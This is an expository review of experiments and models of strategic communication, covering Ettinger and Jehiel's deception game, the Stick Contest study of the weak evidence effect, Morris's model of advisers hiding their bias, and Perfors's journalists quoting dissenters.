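The sessions with fewer machines are the best evidence against the equilibrium. Receivers there had less reason to think a sender was a machine, so the tactic should have become much rarer, but its frequency hardly changed. The sessions in which the fifth period mattered more are less clear evidence. The tactic should have become more common in them and instead became less common, but the observed rate of 19% almost exactly matches the equilibrium rate for those sessions. When receivers knew the senders' payoffs, the rate was also closer to the equilibrium than to the mixture, although Ettinger and Jehiel find it significantly above the equilibrium.

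### What the tactic earned

In equilibrium, an enemy earns about 238 points over the first five periods, no matter when she first lies. She would earn 225 if receivers knew she was an enemy, so posing as a friend gains her very little against receivers who understand the game. In the baseline sessions, senders who used the deceptive tactic earned 361. Those who lied earlier earned 292, which is also above the equilibrium because many receivers tried to guess what an exposed liar would do next instead of answering 0.5.

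The tactic worked because receivers did not become more careful in the fifth period. Among those who had seen no lie, average doubt was 0.33 in the first period and about 0.29 in the fifth, almost the same as in the fourth. Yet deceivers made up about 22% of all senders and machines 20%, so a sender who had told the truth four times was then slightly more likely to lie than not. Among receivers who had still seen no lie by the ninth period, average doubt fell to 0.11. By then, almost all the senders who had not lied were machines.

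These averages also show that receivers were less trusting than the coarse calculation implies. If three quarters of them had a doubt of 0.1 in the fifth period and the others 0.5, the average would be 0.20. The actual average was 0.29, which is still much too low for the danger they faced, but part of the problem was that they learned too little from each truth and then failed to react when the stakes changed.

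Individual answers fit the theory better. Of the receivers who saw four truths, 57% became steadily more trusting through the fifth period, as a coarse receiver would, and 24% turned cautious. Over the first five periods, the cautious group earned about 80 points more than the trusting group. The theory predicts the same difference, because a receiver who expects a lie with probability 0.1 when the true probability is 0.5 loses 80 points in the fifth period.

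In some additional sessions, Ettinger and Jehiel also asked receivers how likely the sender was to be a machine. Receivers who grew steadily more trusting learned no more from a truth in the fifth period than from one in the fourth. The cautious ones hardly changed their minds after the fourth truth but became much more confident that the sender was a machine after the fifth. This is good evidence that the two groups had different models of the sender, because a receiver who expects human senders to lie in the fifth period should learn the most from a truth there.

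### Where the three quarters came from

Ettinger and Jehiel explain the results with an analogy-based sequential equilibrium, in which some players, called coarse, understand only their opponents' average behaviour. In the model, three quarters of senders and three quarters of receivers are coarse. Coarse senders see no connection between what they say now and whether receivers will believe them later, so they lie at random. Rational senders always use the deceptive tactic. Rational receivers imitate coarse ones for four periods so that senders will not realise they are more careful, then raise their doubt to 0.5 in the fifth.

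Ettinger and Jehiel chose the quarter of rational players to match the baseline data. All rational senders use the deceptive tactic, and a coarse sender produces the same sequence by chance one time in 32. If $\beta$ is the rational share, the observed rate of 28% gives:

$$\beta + \frac{1-\beta}{32} = 0.28$$

The solution is 0.26, which they round to one quarter. They used the baseline sessions to choose this share, so the agreement there between 27% and 28% does not test the model. A better test is whether the same share accounts for results they did not use to choose it. It predicts earnings of 371 for deceivers, close to the actual 361, and roughly matches the proportions of trusting and cautious receivers. It is less accurate for senders who lied early, predicting earnings of 235 when they actually earned 292.

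A separate analysis in the appendix does estimate the share of coarse receivers. It allows for noise in their answers and assigns each receiver in each game to the type that best explains his answers. With two types, 58% were coarse. When Ettinger and Jehiel added sceptics, who always put the probability of a lie at 0.5, the shares were 55% coarse, 30% rational and 15% sceptical. Coarse receivers are still the largest group, but their share is below the three quarters in the main model. This method also places every receiver wholly in one group, so it loses the uncertainty about borderline cases that a model with hidden types would keep.

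Neither theory explains the sessions that ended after the fifth period. Senders in those sessions seemed to lie at random, and only 5% used the deceptive tactic. Of the 25 human senders who had told four truths, 12 lied in the fifth period. Including the 60 encounters with machines, the chance of a lie was about 0.14, but receivers' average doubt was 0.38. They trusted too little, and a coarse receiver's estimate of 0.10 would have been nearly right. So whether coarse reasoning harms receivers depends on whether senders exploit it.

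Level-k theory, in which people reason a fixed number of steps beyond a naive starting point, offers another explanation. If naive senders lie at random and naive receivers believe everything, then receivers who reason one step further behave like the coarse receivers, and senders who do so behave like the deceptive senders. But receivers who reason two steps should expect a lie in the fifth period with probability 0.8, and no receivers in the data gave such answers.

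### Learning from being deceived

Playing the game repeatedly did not by itself make baseline receivers more careful. The steadily trusting type made up 56% in the first two games and 56% in the last. But receivers who had met the deceptive tactic in an earlier game were more careful than those who had not. In the fourth and fifth games, 48% of those who had met it were steadily trusting and 30% turned cautious, compared with 74% and 3% of those who had not. The samples were small, but partners were assigned at random, so the difference probably comes from having met the tactic.

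Receivers learned more from being deceived when they knew the senders' payoffs. A receiver who knows only that someone lied to him in the fifth period could attribute the lie to chance. If he also knows that the sender gained most from lying then, he has reason to expect the next sender to do the same. In the sessions where receivers knew the payoffs, 57% of those who had met a deceiver turned cautious, compared with 16% of the others. Deceivers earned 375 and 386 points in the first two games, while other senders earned 298 and 257, but deceivers had no significant advantage in the last three. Even so, Ettinger and Jehiel think the tactic will remain useful outside the laboratory, because inexperienced people keep replacing those who have learned to expect it.

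## A known partisan who chooses the evidence: the Stick Contest

Ettinger and Jehiel's receivers learned more from a deception when they knew what the sender stood to gain. In a trial, the listeners know from the start that the prosecutor wants a conviction. She has to use real evidence, but she chooses which witnesses to call. If she calls only one, whose evidence is circumstantial, jurors may suspect that she has nothing better and become less inclined to convict than before she spoke.

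Evidence that weakly supports a claim lowers people's belief in it, which psychologists call the weak evidence effect. Barnett and colleagues attribute the effect to listeners knowing that the speaker wants to persuade them. They tested this explanation with the Stick Contest, a game in which two contestants argue about the average length of five hidden sticks, and each can show the judge only one.

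### Evidence that backfires

Philip Fernbach, Adam Darlow and Steven Sloman reported five experiments on the effect in 2011. Fang and Li (2025) quote a question from these experiments in *Perceiving Speaker’s Certainty*. Participants read that Afghanistan's government was in a long conflict with Taliban insurgents, and estimated how likely the country was to have a stable government in five years. Some also read that the European Union had pledged 9,000 troops to protect population centres. They gave lower estimates than the other participants, even though people who judged the troops separately thought they would make stability more likely.

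Another question concerned the 2010 elections to the US House of Representatives. According to NHPR's *Is Weak Evidence Better Than No Evidence?* (2013), participants gave a Republican victory an average rating of 64.8 out of 100. Those who first read that a newspaper had endorsed one Republican in a close race gave it 56.3. The effect also appeared when money was at stake. Brown University (2011) describes experiments in which people chose between a certain $10 and $30 if a predicted event happened. Those who had seen weak evidence for the event were less likely to gamble on it.

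Fernbach and his colleagues argue that people concentrate on the cause they are given and forget the others, an explanation that does not involve a speaker. Someone who reads about the endorsement asks whether one endorsement could win the House, while someone who doesn't read about it thinks of better reasons for a Republican victory.

A related effect, faint praise, does depend on the speaker. If someone writing a reference for James says only that he has very good handwriting, an employer will probably think less of him. Adam Harris, Adam Corner and Ulrike Hahn argued in 2013 that this is rational if the writer knows James well and would have mentioned better qualities if he had them, but that the omission means little if the writer hardly knows him. Barnett and colleagues apply similar reasoning to a speaker who wants to win an argument.

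### What a 6-inch stick means

In the Stick Contest, there are five sticks, each between 1 and 9 inches long, with all lengths equally likely. The long contestant wins if the judge decides that their average length is above 5 inches, and the short contestant wins if the judge decides that it is below. Both contestants can see all the sticks. They are partisan, but they cannot invent a stick, so they can mislead the judge only by choosing which ones to show.

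Suppose the long contestant shows a 6-inch stick. A literal judge treats it as a random pick from the five and expects the other four to average 5 inches. His expected average for all five is (6 + 4 × 5)/5, or 5.2 inches, which slightly favours the long side. A pragmatic judge thinks the contestant has shown her longest stick, so he infers that the others lie between 1 and 6 inches. He expects them to average 3.5 inches, so his expected average for all five is (6 + 4 × 3.5)/5, or 4.0 inches.

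The next table extends the calculation to longer sticks and adds the probability that the average is above 5 inches. It treats length as continuous, so ties have no effect.

| Stick shown by the long contestant | Expected average, random pick | Belief in "above 5", random pick | Expected average, longest stick | Belief in "above 5", longest stick |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 inches | 5.2 | 0.58 | 4.0 | 0.04 |
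| 7 inches | 5.4 | 0.66 | 4.6 | 0.29 |
| 8 inches | 5.6 | 0.73 | 5.2 | 0.59 |
| 9 inches | 5.8 | 0.80 | 5.8 | 0.80 |

The two judges agree about a 9-inch stick because no stick can be longer, so knowing it is the longest gives no information about the others. For a judge who expects a contestant to show her longest stick, the evidence backfires against her side when the stick is shorter than about 7.7 inches, which is also the average length of the longest of five sticks.

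The earlier partisan always says yes, so a suspicious listener could give that yes less weight but never treat it as evidence for no. The long contestant also favours one conclusion whatever the truth is, but what she can show depends on the sticks. If she always shows her longest, she is 23 times as likely to show a 6-inch stick when the average is below 5 inches as when it is above. When she shows one, the judge is therefore right to move away from her conclusion, even though she has shown him nothing false.

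The meaning of the stick also depends on which contestant shows it. If the short contestant shows a 6-inch stick and it is the shortest she has, all five are at least 6 inches long, so the average must be above 5. The same stick can therefore justify a belief of 0.04, 0.58 or 1. Barnett and colleagues did not test this last case, because the first stick their judges saw always favoured the contestant who showed it.

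### The persuasive utility

Barnett and colleagues derive the contestant's behaviour from her aims, using the Rational Speech Act framework. Write $s$ for the true state, here the set of five sticks, and $s^*$ for the conclusion the speaker wants the listener to reach. The usefulness of an utterance $u$ to her is:

$$U(u; s, s^*) = \ln P_{L_0}(s \mid u) + \beta \ln P_{L_0}(s^* \mid u)$$

The first term rewards her for leading a literal listener towards the truth. The second, the persuasive utility, rewards her for leading him towards the conclusion she favours. The bias parameter $\beta$ sets how much weight she gives to persuasion. When $\beta = 0$, she is the cooperative speaker of the basic framework.

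In the Stick Contest the first term makes no difference. Every real stick tells the judge the length of one stick and leaves four unknown, so all five are equally informative about the set. Adding the same amount to the utility of every option does not affect the choice between them. With the reliability parameter fixed at 1, the speaker's rule reduces to persuasion alone:

$$P_S(u \mid s, s^*) \propto P_{L_0}(s^* \mid u)^{\beta}$$

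Barnett and colleagues also prove that a longer stick is always at least as persuasive for the long side as a shorter one. The five sticks must total more than 25 inches for their average to exceed 5, so a longer stick lowers the total needed from the other four.

The next table applies the rule to a long contestant whose sticks measure 2, 4, 7, 8 and 9 inches.

| Bias | Shows 2 | Shows 4 | Shows 7 | Shows 8 | Shows 9 |
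|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $\beta$ = 0 | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| $\beta$ = 2.26 | 3% | 8% | 23% | 30% | 36% |
| $\beta$ = 10 | under 1% | under 1% | 10% | 27% | 63% |

A contestant with no bias picks at random, so a pragmatic judge who expects no bias gives the same answers as a literal judge. As the contestant's bias $\beta$ grows, she shows her longest stick more often. In Barnett and colleagues' simulations, the weak evidence effect first appears for sticks just above the midpoint and spreads to longer sticks as the judge expects more bias.

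### What 723 judges did

Barnett and colleagues recruited 804 people online, of whom 723 finished the task and passed the attention checks. In the first phase, participants saw the set of sticks measuring 2, 4, 7, 8 and 9 inches and predicted which one each contestant would show first. In the second, one contestant showed them a stick from a new set that was otherwise hidden. They then judged whether the new set's average length was below or above 5 inches, using a slider from 0 (certain it was below) to 100 (certain it was above).

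The first stick came from either the long contestant, who showed 6, 7, 8 or 9 inches, or the short one, who showed 4, 3, 2 or 1. Each participant saw only one of these sticks, and more saw the weakest, 6 or 4 inches, than any other. The averages below combine the two sides, so a figure under 50 always means the judge moved away from the contestant's conclusion.

In the first phase, 485 people (67%) predicted that a contestant would show her strongest stick first. Those who then saw a weak stick gave an average answer of 34.7 (95% interval 32.3 to 37.3). Among the 238 people who had predicted a weaker choice, the average after a weak stick was 50.1. The evidence therefore backfired only for judges who expected contestants to show their strongest stick first, which is the main prediction of the pragmatic account.

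An earlier sample, from February 2020, gave nearly the same result. Of 708 participants, 60% expected the strongest stick, and a 6-inch stick lowered their average to 37.5. The other 40% showed no weak evidence effect. In that version the long contestant always went first, and the instructions did not say that all lengths were equally likely. The larger study was a replication, and Barnett and colleagues preregistered its analysis before collecting the data.

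The two groups might have differed in attention instead of reasoning. To check, Barnett and colleagues asked participants at the end for a verdict, an estimate of the average, and guesses at the sticks they had not seen. The three answers agreed for 89% of those who had expected the strongest stick and 86% of the others, a difference that was not significant. Removing everyone whose answers disagreed left the main result almost unchanged.

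Participants' explanations also support the pragmatic account. One judge wrote that "the blue would have shown a longer one if it was there". Another thought a very long stick must be balanced by a very short one, which is a mistake when the lengths are independent. But this judge then concluded from the other contestant's choice that there were no very short sticks. Some participants who predicted weaker choices said a contestant would avoid the extremes to gain trust. Perfors, Navarro and Shafto (2018), in *Stronger evidence isn't always better*, suggest a similar motive for communicators who include a dissenting view.

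### Whether the judges doubted enough

The experimenters chose the sticks that the judges saw, so there were no real contestant's habits to show whether the judges' trust was calibrated. Their answers can still be checked against their own predictions. Judges who expected the contestant to show the strongest stick should have answered about 4 after seeing a 6-inch stick, if they were sure of that prediction, but their average answer was 34.7.

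They may have been unsure of it. Suppose, in line with the predictions of the whole sample, that 67% of contestants show their strongest stick, and that the rest pick at random. A random pick is a little more likely than a longest stick to measure 6 inches, so after seeing one, the judge should lower his weight on the strongest-stick type from 0.67 to 0.61. The mixture formula then gives:

$$0.61 \times 0.04 + 0.39 \times 0.58 = 0.25$$

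The average answer across both groups was about 40. By this standard, the judges as a whole trusted the contestants too much, even though most moved in the right direction. *Strategic Disclosure and the Design of Attention* (2026), a theoretical paper on opposed advocates who choose their evidence, cites recent experimental support for "insufficient skepticism" in such settings. Some of the shortfall in skepticism may come from a reluctance to use the ends of the slider.

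### Three models of the judges

Barnett and colleagues fitted three versions of their model to the judges' first answers:

- The homogeneous model treats every judge as pragmatic, with a single value of $\beta$ for the bias they all expect.
- The heterogeneous model adds one population weight, the share of judges who are pragmatic. The rest are literal.
- The speaker-dependent model has a separate population weight for each of three groups: judges who had predicted the strongest stick, the second strongest, or a weaker one.

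The priors were uniform, from 0 to 10 for $\beta$, from 0 to 1 for each weight, and from −0.5 to 0.5 for the slider offset. The noise was fixed at 0.3.

In the speaker-dependent model, the MAP estimate of $\beta$ was 2.26. The pragmatic weight was 0.99 for judges who had expected the strongest stick (0.97 in an appendix figure) and 0.10 for those who had expected weaker evidence.

The estimated bias is lower than the judges' predictions imply. A contestant with a $\beta$ of 2.26 would show the 9-inch stick from the example set only 36% of the time, yet 67% of participants predicted the strongest choice. For her to show it 67% of the time, $\beta$ would have to be above 11, which is outside the prior's range. Either the judges reasoned less strictly from the stick than the model assumes, or they thought the contestants were less predictable than their first choices suggest.

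The offset also accounts for much of the fit, including most of the drop below the midpoint. With $\beta$ at 2.26, a 6-inch stick lowers a pragmatic judge's belief only from 0.50 to about 0.47, because a contestant with that bias often leaves longer sticks unshown. The fitted offset of −0.11 then lowers the prediction to 0.36, close to the observed 0.347. The same offset lowers a literal judge's belief from 0.58 to 0.47, compared with an observed 0.50. Pragmatic reasoning still explains most of the difference between the groups in the fitted model.

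A preference for one end of the slider probably does not fully explain the offset, since answers to the short and long contestants differed by only 1.6 points out of 100. The offset may partly reflect a general reluctance to side with whichever contestant is speaking, which the model does not represent.

### What the population weights measure

A weight of 0.97 means that the pragmatic model describes nearly all the judges in the group, not that any of them was 97% sure that the contestant was biased. A judge who thinks a contestant is equally likely to show her longest stick or pick one at random would, by Bayes' rule, have a belief of 0.35 after seeing a 6-inch stick. That is almost exactly the average answer of the group that expected the strongest evidence. So everyone in a group could reason pragmatically and still be quite unsure how the contestant chooses.

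The weight of 0.10 is harder to interpret. A pragmatic judge who expects no bias gives the same answers as a literal one, so the fit cannot distinguish people who ignore the contestant's motives from people who think she chooses a stick without bias. The second description does not suit these judges well, because all of them, including the "literal" ones, said at the end of the task that both contestants were biased in the expected direction. Barnett and colleagues had excluded anyone who rated a contestant as near neutral or biased the wrong way.

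Expecting a weaker stick does not always justify an answer of 50 either. If the 6-inch stick is the contestant's second longest, one of the others is between 6 and 9 inches and the remaining three are between 1 and 6. The expected average length is 4.8 inches, and the probability that the average exceeds 5 is 0.36, so a judge who expected the second-longest stick should also have lowered his belief. If the 6-inch stick is the third longest, the expected average is 5.6 inches, and a judge who expected the third-longest stick should have raised his belief. An average answer of 50.1 could come from a mixture of these two kinds of judge, from people who forgot their predictions when they changed roles, or from people who did not know what to conclude.

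The weights are best read as evidence of a correlation between people's predictions about speakers and how they interpret evidence. They do not measure how strongly anyone held those predictions or show that the predictions caused the judgments. People who think more carefully might both predict that a speaker will show the strongest stick and draw the right inference from a weak one. Barnett and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest an experiment that first trains participants on speakers who tend to show either strong or weak evidence. They also note that every participant played the contestant before playing the judge, which may have encouraged pragmatic reasoning that people would not do spontaneously.

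### How much the model comparison adds

Barnett and colleagues compared their three models with a family of anchor-and-adjust models, which have no speaker in them. These compare the strength of the evidence, $s(u)$, with a reference point $R$, and move belief by a fraction $\eta$ of the difference:

$$P(\text{claim} \mid u) = P(\text{claim}) + \eta\,[s(u) - R]$$

In the simpler version, $R$ is 0, the strength of a 5-inch stick, so a 6-inch stick always raises belief. In the other, $R$ is a "minimum acceptable strength", which the analyst estimates from the data. Suppose a 6-inch stick has a strength of 0.23, a 9-inch stick has a strength of 0.48, and $R$ is 0.30. If $\eta$ is one half and belief starts at 0.50, the 6-inch stick lowers belief to 0.47 and the 9-inch stick raises it to 0.59.

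The table gives each model's highest log-likelihood, where higher is better, and its WAIC, where lower is better.

| Model | Version | Log-likelihood | WAIC and standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anchor-and-adjust | Reference point of 0 | −28.1 | 57.7 ± 9.9 |
| Anchor-and-adjust | Minimum acceptable strength | 8.2 | −13.3 ± 9.6 |
| Anchor-and-adjust | Mixture of the two | 8.2 | −11.3 ± 9.5 |
| Pragmatic | Homogeneous | 8.1 | −13.3 ± 9.5 |
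| Pragmatic | Heterogeneous | 8.1 | −10.5 ± 9.3 |
| Pragmatic | Speaker-dependent | 12.0 | −16.4 ± 9.1 |

The data clearly rule out the reference point of 0, but the other five models differ little. Adding a single population weight to the pragmatic model did not improve its likelihood and made its WAIC worse by 2.8. This is unsurprising, because the answers alone hardly distinguish literal from pragmatic judges. After a weak stick, the fitted predictions for the two kinds of judge are only about 0.11 apart, while the noise is 0.3. Even an answer that exactly matches the pragmatic prediction is only 1.07 times as likely to come from a pragmatic judge as from a literal one. The first-phase predictions help distinguish them, which is why the weights become useful only when each group has its own.

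The speaker-dependent model leads by about 3 points on WAIC, with standard errors of about 9. Barnett and colleagues say that this justifies the added complexity, but a lead this small is weak evidence. The printed standard errors are for each model's own score. A proper test of the lead needs the standard error of the difference between the two models, which the paper does not report. It is often smaller, because both models tend to mispredict the same people. On PSIS-LOO, the leave-one-out score, the lead is 2.5 points on a scale half the size. The standard errors printed for that score are the same as those for WAIC, but they should be about half as large, so one set is probably wrong.

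The assumed noise, a standard deviation of 0.3, probably makes the difference between the models look too small. The reported likelihoods imply that the judges' answers differed from the predictions with a standard deviation of about 0.22. With that value, the speaker-dependent model's lead in log-likelihood over the homogeneous model would grow from 3.9 to about 7.

The direct comparison of the two groups is much stronger evidence than any of these scores. After a weak stick, their average answers differed by 15.4 points, more than six times the standard error of the difference. The model comparison adds little beyond showing that a pragmatic model can reproduce this difference with a plausible mechanism.

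An appendix shows posterior predictions from the speaker-dependent model and the anchor-and-adjust mixture beside 95% intervals for the data, with a separate panel for each first-phase prediction. The anchor-and-adjust mixture predicts the same answers in every panel because it does not use what participants expected of the speaker, whereas the speaker-dependent model's predictions can differ between panels. The plots show how well each model fits the group averages, but not whether individual judges fall into two types.

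### A reference point that depends on the speaker

The idea of a minimum acceptable strength comes from *When negative evidence increases confidence* (McKenzie, Lee and Chen, 2002). Participants heard two sides of a dispute, and a weak case for one side often made them more confident in the other. This was more likely when the first case they heard had been strong.

Barnett and colleagues call the anchor-and-adjust models "asocial", but the label does not fit this version well. McKenzie and colleagues say that people set a high reference point because they expect each side to give a biased summary of the evidence. A weak case moves people in the intended direction when it is clearly unbiased. This is very close to the pragmatic account. In the Stick Contest, a judge behaves as if his reference point were 7.7 inches when he expects the longest stick, and 5 inches when he expects a random pick.

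The similarity explains why the two homogeneous models have the same WAIC. It also makes the final comparison uneven, because Barnett and colleagues gave only the pragmatic model access to the first-phase predictions. A fairer comparison would give the anchor-and-adjust model a separate reference point for each of the three groups, and it might then do just as well. Barnett and colleagues recognise that anchor-and-adjust models could link the reference point to the source of the evidence. The pragmatic model would still have the advantage of explaining where the reference point comes from, since it derives the 7.7 inches from the contestant's aims and the range of possible lengths.

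Neither account fully explains what happened when the other contestant showed a second stick. Some judges again reacted against weak evidence. For example, those who had seen a 7-inch stick from the long contestant became slightly more confident that the average was above 5 after the short contestant showed a 4-inch one. But when the two sticks were equally strong evidence, judges favoured the side that had gone second, although the evidence should have cancelled out. Barnett and colleagues treat this as a separate order effect, which a model of the speaker's motives would need to add to its predictions.

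### Forgotten causes or missing evidence

Fernbach and his colleagues rejected the pragmatic explanation. According to their paper's abstract, reproduced in the online discussion *Weak supporting evidence can undermine belief*, their second experiment ruled out the idea that weak evidence implies that there is no stronger evidence. Several people in the discussion were unconvinced, because someone who makes a claim usually gives the best evidence for it.

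Fernbach's explanation and that of Barnett and colleagues both predict that weak evidence can backfire, so showing the effect again would not help to choose between them. They differ on when it should occur. If people simply forget other causes, as Fernbach's explanation holds, their reaction to a 6-inch stick should not depend on how they expect a contestant to choose. In the Stick Contest, their reaction did depend on that expectation, though Barnett and colleagues do not claim that Fernbach's explanation is wrong.

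The game also gives the judge few other causes to neglect. Someone estimating the chance of a Republican victory may think of unemployment or the president's popularity, but forget them when told of one endorsement. In the Stick Contest, a judge has no reason to favour either side before the first stick appears, so neglect of other causes cannot easily explain why a 6-inch stick takes his estimate below 50. This difference also limits what we can infer from the game about the original experiments, where participants did have other causes to consider and no contestant stood to gain from their answers. People may both neglect other causes and draw inferences from a speaker's choice of evidence, with the importance of each depending on whether they see the evidence as someone's argument.

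Brown University reports that Sloman, drawing on the original findings, suggested that a politician could undermine an opposing position by emphasising its weakest argument. The accounts differ on whether this would work. It should work on people who focus on the argument in front of them and forget the rest, but not on a pragmatic listener who knows that the politician picked it. He would infer that the opponent's other arguments are stronger, just as a judge would infer that the other sticks are longer if the short contestant's best stick measured 6 inches.

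## Speakers who hide their bias

Everyone in the Stick Contest knew which side each contestant was on. In other settings, listeners often have to infer a speaker's bias from what she says. A biased speaker who knows this may tone down her case, and an unbiased one may withhold a true report because a biased speaker would say the same thing.

Morris (2001), in *Political Correctness*, describes a social scientist who is not racist but has concluded that affirmative action is a poor remedy for racism. If she says so, the policy maker she advises will think it more likely that she is racist and will discount her advice on other subjects. She may therefore recommend affirmative action. She and the policy maker want the same things, and she cares about her reputation only because she wants him to listen to her later.

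### A true report that lowers trust

In Morris's model, an adviser and a decision-maker face two yes-or-no questions in turn. For each question, yes and no are equally likely, and the adviser sees a signal that is right with probability $a$, where $1/2 < a < 1$. She reports yes or no, the decision-maker states a probability that the answer is yes, and then both learn the truth. His loss is the squared error multiplied by the question's importance. With probability $w$ the adviser is unbiased and wants to keep his loss small. Otherwise she is a partisan who wants him to state as high a probability as possible.

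The adviser has no reason to protect her reputation on the second matter, so an unbiased adviser tells the truth and a partisan says yes regardless of the truth. A yes therefore influences the decision-maker more if he trusts her, so both kinds of adviser have a reason to want his trust.

On the first matter, suppose that an unbiased adviser again tells the truth. A partisan says yes whenever her signal is yes, and with probability $q$ when it is no. If the adviser says yes and proves right, the decision-maker's weight on her being unbiased becomes:

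$$w' = \frac{wa}{wa + (1-w)\,[a + (1-a)q]}$$

This is below $w$ whenever $q$ is above zero, which it must be, because if partisans never lied, they would lose no trust by saying yes and would start to say it always. An unbiased adviser therefore loses trust by saying yes even when she is right, and gains trust by saying no even when she is wrong. Morris proves that this holds in every equilibrium in which the first report carries any information. It also happened in the first worked example, where a yes that turned out to be true lowered the weight on honesty from 0.5 to 0.47.

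### When the information is lost

Suppose that signals are right 75% of the time, half of advisers are unbiased, and partisans care equally about the two matters. Partisans then always say yes on the first matter. The decision-maker states a probability of 0.58 after a yes and 0.25 after a no. If a yes proves right, the probability that the adviser is unbiased falls from 0.5 to 0.43, and if it proves wrong, the probability falls to 0.20. A no raises it to 1, because only unbiased advisers say no.

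An unbiased adviser who sees a yes must choose between a good decision now and more influence later. Telling the truth reduces the decision-maker's expected loss on the first matter by 0.222 per unit of importance. Saying no would reduce his loss on the second matter by 0.019, because he would trust her completely. She tells the truth unless the second matter is at least 12 times as important as the first.

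An adviser loses less by hiding the truth when more advisers do it. If unbiased advisers reported only half of the yeses they saw, the decision-maker would give less weight to either report, stating 0.55 after a yes and 0.42 after a no. An unbiased adviser would then lose 0.071 instead of 0.222 by giving a false no, which would be worthwhile if the second matter were only three times as important as the first. Partisans would also lose their reason to say yes, because a yes would raise the decision-maker's answer by 0.13 on the first matter but lower it by more than 0.2 on the second. But if both kinds of adviser say no whatever they have seen, the decision-maker learns nothing about the matter or about them.

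Morris proves that this is the only possible result when the second matter is important enough relative to the first. An unbiased adviser who cares a great deal about showing that she is unbiased then cannot show it. Information is certain to be lost only when the first matter is relatively minor, which limits the damage. Concern for reputation can also benefit the decision-maker by making partisans less biased and helping him learn whom to trust.

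The result requires the partisan to lean in one known direction. The enemy in Sobel's model instead wants the listener to be wrong. Telling the truth therefore never makes a friend look like an enemy, so friends can always be honest. The problem also disappears if the adviser can prove what she saw. It is most serious for expert opinions that nobody else can check.

### A price for seeming biased

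In an appendix to the Stick Contest paper, Barnett and colleagues extend their model to a judge who does not know how biased a contestant is. He infers the sticks $s$ and the bias $\beta$ together from the stick $u$ that she shows:

$$P_{L_1}(s, \beta \mid u) \propto P_{S_1}(u \mid s, \beta)\,P(s)$$

The formula has no prior on $\beta$, which amounts to treating every degree of bias as equally likely at the start. A contestant who knows that the judge reasons this way may want to avoid seeming biased. Her choice depends on the belief she produces in her conclusion $s^*$, less a cost:

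$$P_{S_2}(u \mid s, \beta) \propto \exp\big(|\beta| \ln[P_{L_1}(s^* \mid u) - c\,C(u)]\big)$$

Here $C(u)$ is the average size of the bias that the judge would infer from the stick, and $c$ sets how much the speaker minds appearing biased. As printed, the formula subtracts this penalty inside the logarithm, so it is undefined when the penalty exceeds the belief.

A simpler version shows how the two aims conflict. Suppose the judge thinks the long contestant is equally likely to show her longest stick, as a persuader would, or to pick one at random. Her sticks measure 2, 4, 7, 8 and 9 inches, as in the earlier example.

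| Stick shown | Judge's weight on a persuader | Judge's belief in "above 5" |
|---|---|---|
| 9 inches | 0.83 | 0.80 |
| 8 inches | 0.75 | 0.63 |
| 7 inches | 0.61 | 0.43 |
| 4 inches | 0.09 | 0.38 |
| 2 inches | below 0.01 | 0.26 |

Suppose a contestant values each stick at the judge's belief in her side minus $c$ times the probability he gives to her being a persuader. She then shows the 9-inch stick when $c$ is below 0.56 and the 4-inch stick when it is above. The 4-inch stick is evidence against her own side, but it makes her look almost impartial. The 7-inch and 8-inch sticks are never her best choice, because they lower the judge's belief a lot and his suspicion only a little. This judge would therefore give her little credit for showing a slightly weaker stick, which some participants said a contestant should do to seem fair.

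### A judge who expects caution

Barnett and colleagues then added a third kind of judge, who knows that contestants may be trying to look impartial. They fitted a mixture of literal judges, pragmatic judges and these more sophisticated judges to the answers of each group of participants.

| Speaker-dependent model | Maximum log-likelihood | WAIC | PSIS-LOO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two levels of judge | 12.0 | −16.4 ± 9.1 | −9.2 ± 9.1 |
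| Three levels of judge | 16.2 | −18.3 ± 8.9 | −9.2 ± 8.9 |

The three-level model leads by 4.2 in log-likelihood. That would be worth 8.4 points of WAIC if WAIC did not penalize extra flexibility, but WAIC improves by only 1.9. The models tie on the leave-one-out score. The tie may be a misprint, because the leave-one-out score is half the WAIC in all of Barnett and colleagues' other results, and half of −16.4 is −8.2. Even with that correction, the lead would be one point, which is far too small to show which model predicts better.

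The experiment was also poorly suited to detecting this kind of reasoning, because the judges had little hidden bias to infer. The new part of the model describes cautious contestants, but Barnett and colleagues fitted it only to the judges' answers. They expect it to help explain why some speakers hold back their strongest evidence, but leave testing this to future work.

### Too much agreement

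Perfors and colleagues tested whether people hold back strong evidence and whether listeners find it suspicious. In their first study, 566 people imagined being journalists who could quote at most three of their 5, 10 or 15 interviews. Some were writing about scientists' views on whether humans cause climate change, and others about whether local people would vote for a candidate. All but one of the interviewees were 90% to 96% confident, and the dissenter was 4% confident.

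A journalist who wanted only to convey the average view should have quoted the dissenter when there were five interviews but not when there were more. Three quotations average 63% confidence with the dissenter and 93% without. The average among five interviewees was 75%, which is closer to 63%, while the average among 15 was 87%, which is closer to 93%. Yet in every condition, most participants quoted the dissenter. The number of interviews made no difference, with the data favouring no effect by about 49 to 1. Progressives left the dissenter out more often when the subject was climate change, while conservatives treated the two subjects alike.

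In the second study, 571 people read an article that quoted two or three interviewees, with or without a dissenter among them. They judged whether the journalist was impartial, biased, or biased but trying to look impartial. The most common answer was "biased" when everyone quoted agreed and "impartial" when the article included a dissenter.

Perfors and colleagues call this a strong evidence effect, by analogy with the weak evidence effect. However, readers of unanimous articles were still more confident in the claim, averaging 82.8% against 69.0% for readers who also saw the dissenter. Readers of the unanimous articles may have discounted the quotations because they suspected the journalist, but showing this would require a comparison with readers who believed the same quotations were picked at random.

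When the journalist left out the dissenter, readers' confidence was close to the true average among 10 or 15 interviewees, but she looked biased. Including the dissenter protected her reputation but led readers to underestimate the agreement. It is less certain that participants quoted the dissenter to protect their reputation. Perfors and colleagues point out that participants may have wanted to show the range of opinion, or given too much weight to a rare view. The instructions also reminded participants that they wanted to be a trusted news source, which may have made them think about how they looked.

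### Choosing among truths

A speaker can also mislead by choosing which truths to report. *A Computational Account of Epistemic Vigilance* (Fang, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an investigator, paid by a drug company, who truthfully reports that some patients improved but omits that most did not. The paper compares a simulated credulous listener, which assumes that the speaker is trying to inform, with a vigilant one, which allows for bias by considering what else the speaker could have said. The credulous listener learns quickly from informative speakers but is easily misled by persuasive ones. The vigilant listener learns more slowly but comes closer to the truth even when the speaker only wants to persuade.

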